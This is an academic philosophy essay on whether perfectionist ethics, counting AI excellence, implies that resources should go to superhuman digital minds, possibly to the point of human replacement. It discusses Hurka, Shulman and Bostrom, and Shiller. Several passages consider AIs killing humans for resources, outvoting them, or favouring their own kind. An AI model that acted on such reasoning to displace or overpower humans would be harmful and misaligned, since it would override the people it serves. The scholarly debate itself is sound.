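Suppose tests like these eventually convince us that an AI knows and achieves far more than any human. What we should do then depends on a perfectionist's moral principle as well as their account of the good. Hurka's principle is that everyone should promote the greatest development of human nature in all humans at all times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this very demanding, because people have to give others' perfection the same weight as their own and, as far as that leaves room, develop themselves as much as they can. A physicist who could do more for science by paying to train two gifted students than by continuing her own research should probably pay for their training. If the AI's excellence counts too, and the AI could do more with the laboratory's electricity than she and the students could together, it seems that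 she should let the AI use it.

### Adding up across lives

To apply the principle, a perfectionist needs a rule for combining the values of different lives. If each life has a single score for its knowledge, achievement and health, the simplest rule is to add the scores. But then a thousand lives at 50 have the same total as 100,000 lives at 0.5, and one more life at 0.5 makes the larger population better. Derek Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Hurka thinks it is even more repellent when the values are perfectionist, which is partly why he rejects adding the scores.

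Taking the average avoids the result, but it implies that adding an excellent life can make things worse. If everyone alive scores 50 and a child is born whose excellent life will score 45, the average falls, although nobody else does any worse.

In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) proposes principles on which adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many. He compares this with the great efforts we make to save the last members of an endangered species. *Population Ethics* explains that such theories come close to using the sum for small populations and the average for large ones. A reply in Philosophical Studies, *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, argues that this compromise is no improvement on either. Hurka nevertheless defended an intermediate view for perfectionist values in his book.

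A perfectionist could instead consider only the best lives. On what the encyclopedia calls the "superman" version, the excellence of someone like Socrates or Goethe has absolute weight and everyone else's has none. Hurka attributes a view like this to Nietzsche, but *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) disputes his reading, arguing that Nietzsche did not give everyone the goal of perfecting the best. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a translation of an essay from 2007, also points out that Nietzsche's will to power is essential to everything, though it is stronger in a human than in a mollusc, and in a mollusc than in a stone. If these views are combined, a machine could take Goethe's place, and no human's excellence, including Goethe's, would then have any weight.

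A less extreme option is to count everyone but give extra weight to greater perfections, so that a life with twice as much perfection has more than twice the value. On this view, raising someone's perfection from 99 to 100 is worth more than raising someone's from 9 to 10, while an egalitarian perfectionist would value the two improvements equally.

Parfit considered giving the best things in life absolute priority over lesser goods. The encyclopedia objects that seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque but can't be infinitely better. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* adds that the priority doesn't avoid Parfit's problem, because a life with some of the best things could still be barely worth living if it also contained enough suffering. The Picasso objection applies equally to machines, since an AI's theory of the tides could be deeper than the physicist's without being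 infinitely more valuable.

### Two worlds

The scores in this example are invented. World A contains ten humans who score 5 each and one AI that scores 100. World B contains no humans and two AIs that score 100 each. One rule in the table squares each score before adding, which is one way to give extra weight to greater perfections. The last rule multiplies the average score by a number to which the first life contributes 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, which is one way to make additional lives count for less. Neither formula is Hurka's.

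| Rule | A, if all count | B, if all count | A, if only humans count | B, if only humans count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | About 13.6 | 100 | 5 | No lives to average |
| Best single life | 100 | 100 | 5 | No lives to compare |
| Sum of squares | 10,250 | 20,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Diminishing value | About 27.3 | 150 | About 10 | 0 |

If everyone counts, world B is better under every rule except the best-single-life rule, under which the two worlds tie. If only humans count, world A is better under every rule that allows a comparison. So the ranking reverses only when we change who counts.

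This result might depend on the numbers we chose, so suppose we add more humans to world A, each with a score of 5. If everyone counts, A overtakes B on the sum once it has more than twenty humans, and on the sum of squares once it has more than 400. On the average, the best single life and the diminishing-value rule, A never overtakes B, however many of these humans we add. The choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal, but only if we count the AIs. If we count only humans, a single human with any score above zero makes A better than B, which has no humans, and adding a million AIs to B wouldn't change this.

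If each kind of being has its own standard and no common scale connects them, we can't combine their scores. A perfectionist could still prefer world A, perhaps because it contains flourishing beings of two kinds, but she couldn't base that preference on a total. But if she applies one measure of reason to both kinds, she can add their scores for reason.

### The argument for replacing humans

Nobody would have to choose between two such worlds if humans and AIs never competed for anything. Spinoza thought that we don't have to compete for the most important goods, such as understanding, since one person's understanding doesn't reduce anyone else's and may increase it. An AI that explained a theorem to us would add to our understanding without reducing its own. But proving the theorem would have used electricity that we could no longer use for anything else.

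Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind wouldn't need food or housing, developers could copy it quickly, and it might think thousands of times faster than a human. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

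Though their subject is well-being, they include the goods that perfectionists value. They cite an account of achievement by Hurka and Tasioulas and imagine digital "super-achievers" that carry out ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation or concentration. Hurka's measure sets no limit on how many smaller goals such a project could include, so an AI's score could keep rising long after a human had run out of time.

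The argument also doesn't depend much on how large the best minds would be. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a mind's value rises more slowly than the resources it needs, we could produce the greatest total value by building vast numbers of tiny minds. If value rises faster, a few giant minds would be better. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size were the best use of resources. A perfectionist who gives extra weight to greater perfections has a further reason to prefer the giant minds.

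"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" concludes that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should give all resources to super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more well-being from resources than we do, and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful to them. The paper doesn't recommend this, but a perfectionist who adds up excellence across all rational beings seems to face the same conclusion.

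Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once artificial beings could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, the decent thing would be to let our species die out and leave the resources to them. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of our own, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our diseases and our cruelty. His argument starts from climate change. If we go on damaging the climate for our own gain, the people who suffer later may owe their existence to that decision, since different people would have been born if we had acted differently. Most of us still think the damage would be wrong. Shiller sees no good way to accept this and deny that we should also make the future much better when that would take comparatively little sacrifice, even if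 it changes who will exist.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation of humans could have fewer children than the one before, and the last humans would have artificial beings for company. He also doesn't claim that people would do wrong by refusing.

One can adapt the argument to perfectionism by replacing "better lives" with "more excellent lives". This removes an objection that Shiller takes seriously, which is that a life without imperfections would contain no real obstacles to overcome. He answers that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections would be good for them. Hurka wouldn't need this answer, because he counts a complex success as an achievement even if it was effortless. But Hurka also values contributing to traditions that others will carry on, and the last humans might have nobody to continue theirs. This would be a small loss only if the artificial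 beings took over human traditions as well as starting their own.

Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that we could keep a token number of humans, citing Hurka's article on population size. The article supports him only if we count humans separately, because then the first few thousand would add far more value than later ones. If we count all rational beings together, a few thousand humans among trillions of AIs would add hardly anything.

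The same question about counting applies to the AIs. If the second AI in world B is an exact copy of the first, Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether it is a new individual or the same one running twice. If it is the same individual, world B has a sum of 100 instead of 200, and world A is better even though every rational being counts. If it is a new individual, we could double the world's excellence by copying a file. Hurka gives little value to learning more truths of a kind one already knows, but this applies within a single mind. In the book he also discusses a view that values the first achievement of a good above any later ones. A perfectionist who held this view could give the copy much less credit, but would also give less credit to human students who rediscovered what an AI already knew.

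### What a perfectionist can say in reply

Perfectionists who restrict the theory to humans can reject the argument for replacement on that ground alone, but those who count an AI's excellence exactly as they would a human's need another reply.

A principle that only maximises excellence could require us to sacrifice people with little potential for people with a great deal. The encyclopedia suggests that perfectionists could avoid this by limiting how anyone may pursue the goal. We would have to respect each person's perfection, or capacity for it, even when destroying it would produce more excellence overall. This limit would forbid an AI to kill us for our resources, and would also forbid us to erase a rational AI to free its computers for human students.

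How much protection the limit provides depends on whether anything can override it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that no principles of this sort are self-evident. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, answers that Sidgwick hadn't clearly grasped the idea, which W. D. Ross later introduced, of a duty that holds other things being equal. For example, you should keep your promise to meet a friend, but not if that means leaving an injured stranger by the road. Hurka thinks a moderate view based on such duties avoids many of Sidgwick's objections. But if enough good can override the duty not to kill, and an AI's excellence has no upper limit, then some amount of it might justify killing us. A perfectionist could reply that no amount of knowledge or achievement can override this duty. That is plausible, since hardly anyone thinks a mathematician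 may kill a person to prove a theorem, however important.

Moral limits on harming people provide only a weak objection to Shiller's proposal, because it doesn't involve harming anyone. If people freely decide to have fewer children, and the last humans live well, it is hard to identify anyone whose rights the change violates.

Perfectionists can also treat the promotion of excellence as one moral principle among several, as John Rawls noted they often do. The other principles might include fairness and the right to decide whether to have children. This reply still works if perfectionism applies to beings that are not human. Even if a machine does better physics than any human, it doesn't follow that people have a duty to stop having children to make room for it.

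However, adding a principle of equality to perfectionism might leave humans with less than they had before. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken most of the jobs. If digital minds have an equal right to the income and can multiply rapidly, an equal payment would soon be too small for a human to live on. The digital minds could also outvote us under majority rule.

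Shulman and Bostrom suggest considering how we would treat humans with the same powers. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, governments would presumably restrict how many they had. Similar restrictions on digital minds needn't be unfair. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), they add that two beings can have the same moral status without a claim to the same treatment. For instance, a doctor might give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient will benefit from it for longer.

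A more personal reply is that we may favour our own projects and our own kind. Some perfectionists already hold a stronger view. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formally egoistic versions of the theory derive all of a person's duties from the pursuit of her own perfection. On such a view, the physicist would have no reason to hand over her electricity unless doing so was part of her own good, perhaps as an exercise of benevolence. Hurka's principle gives everyone the same goal, so he would have to add a permission to favour oneself to some extent.

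The permission fits some forms of perfectionism better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Hurka, if the goal is to develop human nature, it is rather mysterious why each person's own development should have special value for her. If the goal is to achieve objective goods, it is more plausible that she has a special interest in the success of her own life. So an objective-goods perfectionist, who can most easily grant that an AI's knowledge is good, can also better defend the physicist's permission to continue her own research.

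Getting from favouring oneself to favouring one's species takes a further step. Bostrom and Shulman note that parents can have special obligations to their own children while recognising that other children have the same moral status. Perhaps humans could similarly favour humans without giving AIs a lower moral status. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression. They also point out that if partiality is based on a shared social life, we may have closer ties to an AI we work with every day than to a human stranger on another continent.

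An AI with full scope would have the same permission, and could favour its own projects or other AIs. According to the encyclopedia, letting people favour their own perfection may seem to allow them to harm others for its sake. That is alarming if one party is much more powerful than the other, so a perfectionist who relies on the permission has to combine it with limits on harming. Even then, the permission shows only that we don't have to make way for AIs. Someone who accepted both replies could still think world B would be better than world A.

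### Sharing

A perfectionist might also hesitate because she isn't sure whether an AI's excellence counts. If she simply maximises the expected sum, this uncertainty protects humans less than one might expect. In the two-worlds example, A has the higher expected sum only if she is more than 50 per cent confident that only human excellence counts. If world B contained twenty AIs instead of two, she would have to be more than about 97 per cent confident. These calculations assume that a point of excellence is worth the same whichever theory is true, which is open to question. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible to respond to such uncertainty by setting aside some resources for existing humans, even if spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

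"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries (digital minds that would gain far more well-being from resources than humans do), and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. According to the paper, the third policy is nearly as good as the second from a utilitarian point of view. It might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous by present standards.

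The compromise should appeal to most perfectionists too. If excellence rises in proportion to resources, the sum would fall by at most about 0.01 per cent. The average needn't fall much either, since a million AIs with an excellence of 100 and a thousand humans with an excellence of 5 would average about 99.9. Even a perfectionist who cares only about the best single life could accept the compromise, unless that life required the last fraction of the resources.

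Making the arrangement last would be harder, since the AIs would be far more numerous and capable than we are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing a large majority of digital minds to want to preserve it, though they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent. For a perfectionist like Green, the answer would depend partly on whether these minds could question their own preferences. If their designers made that impossible, humans might be safer, but the AIs would lack the capacity that Green thought most worth developing.
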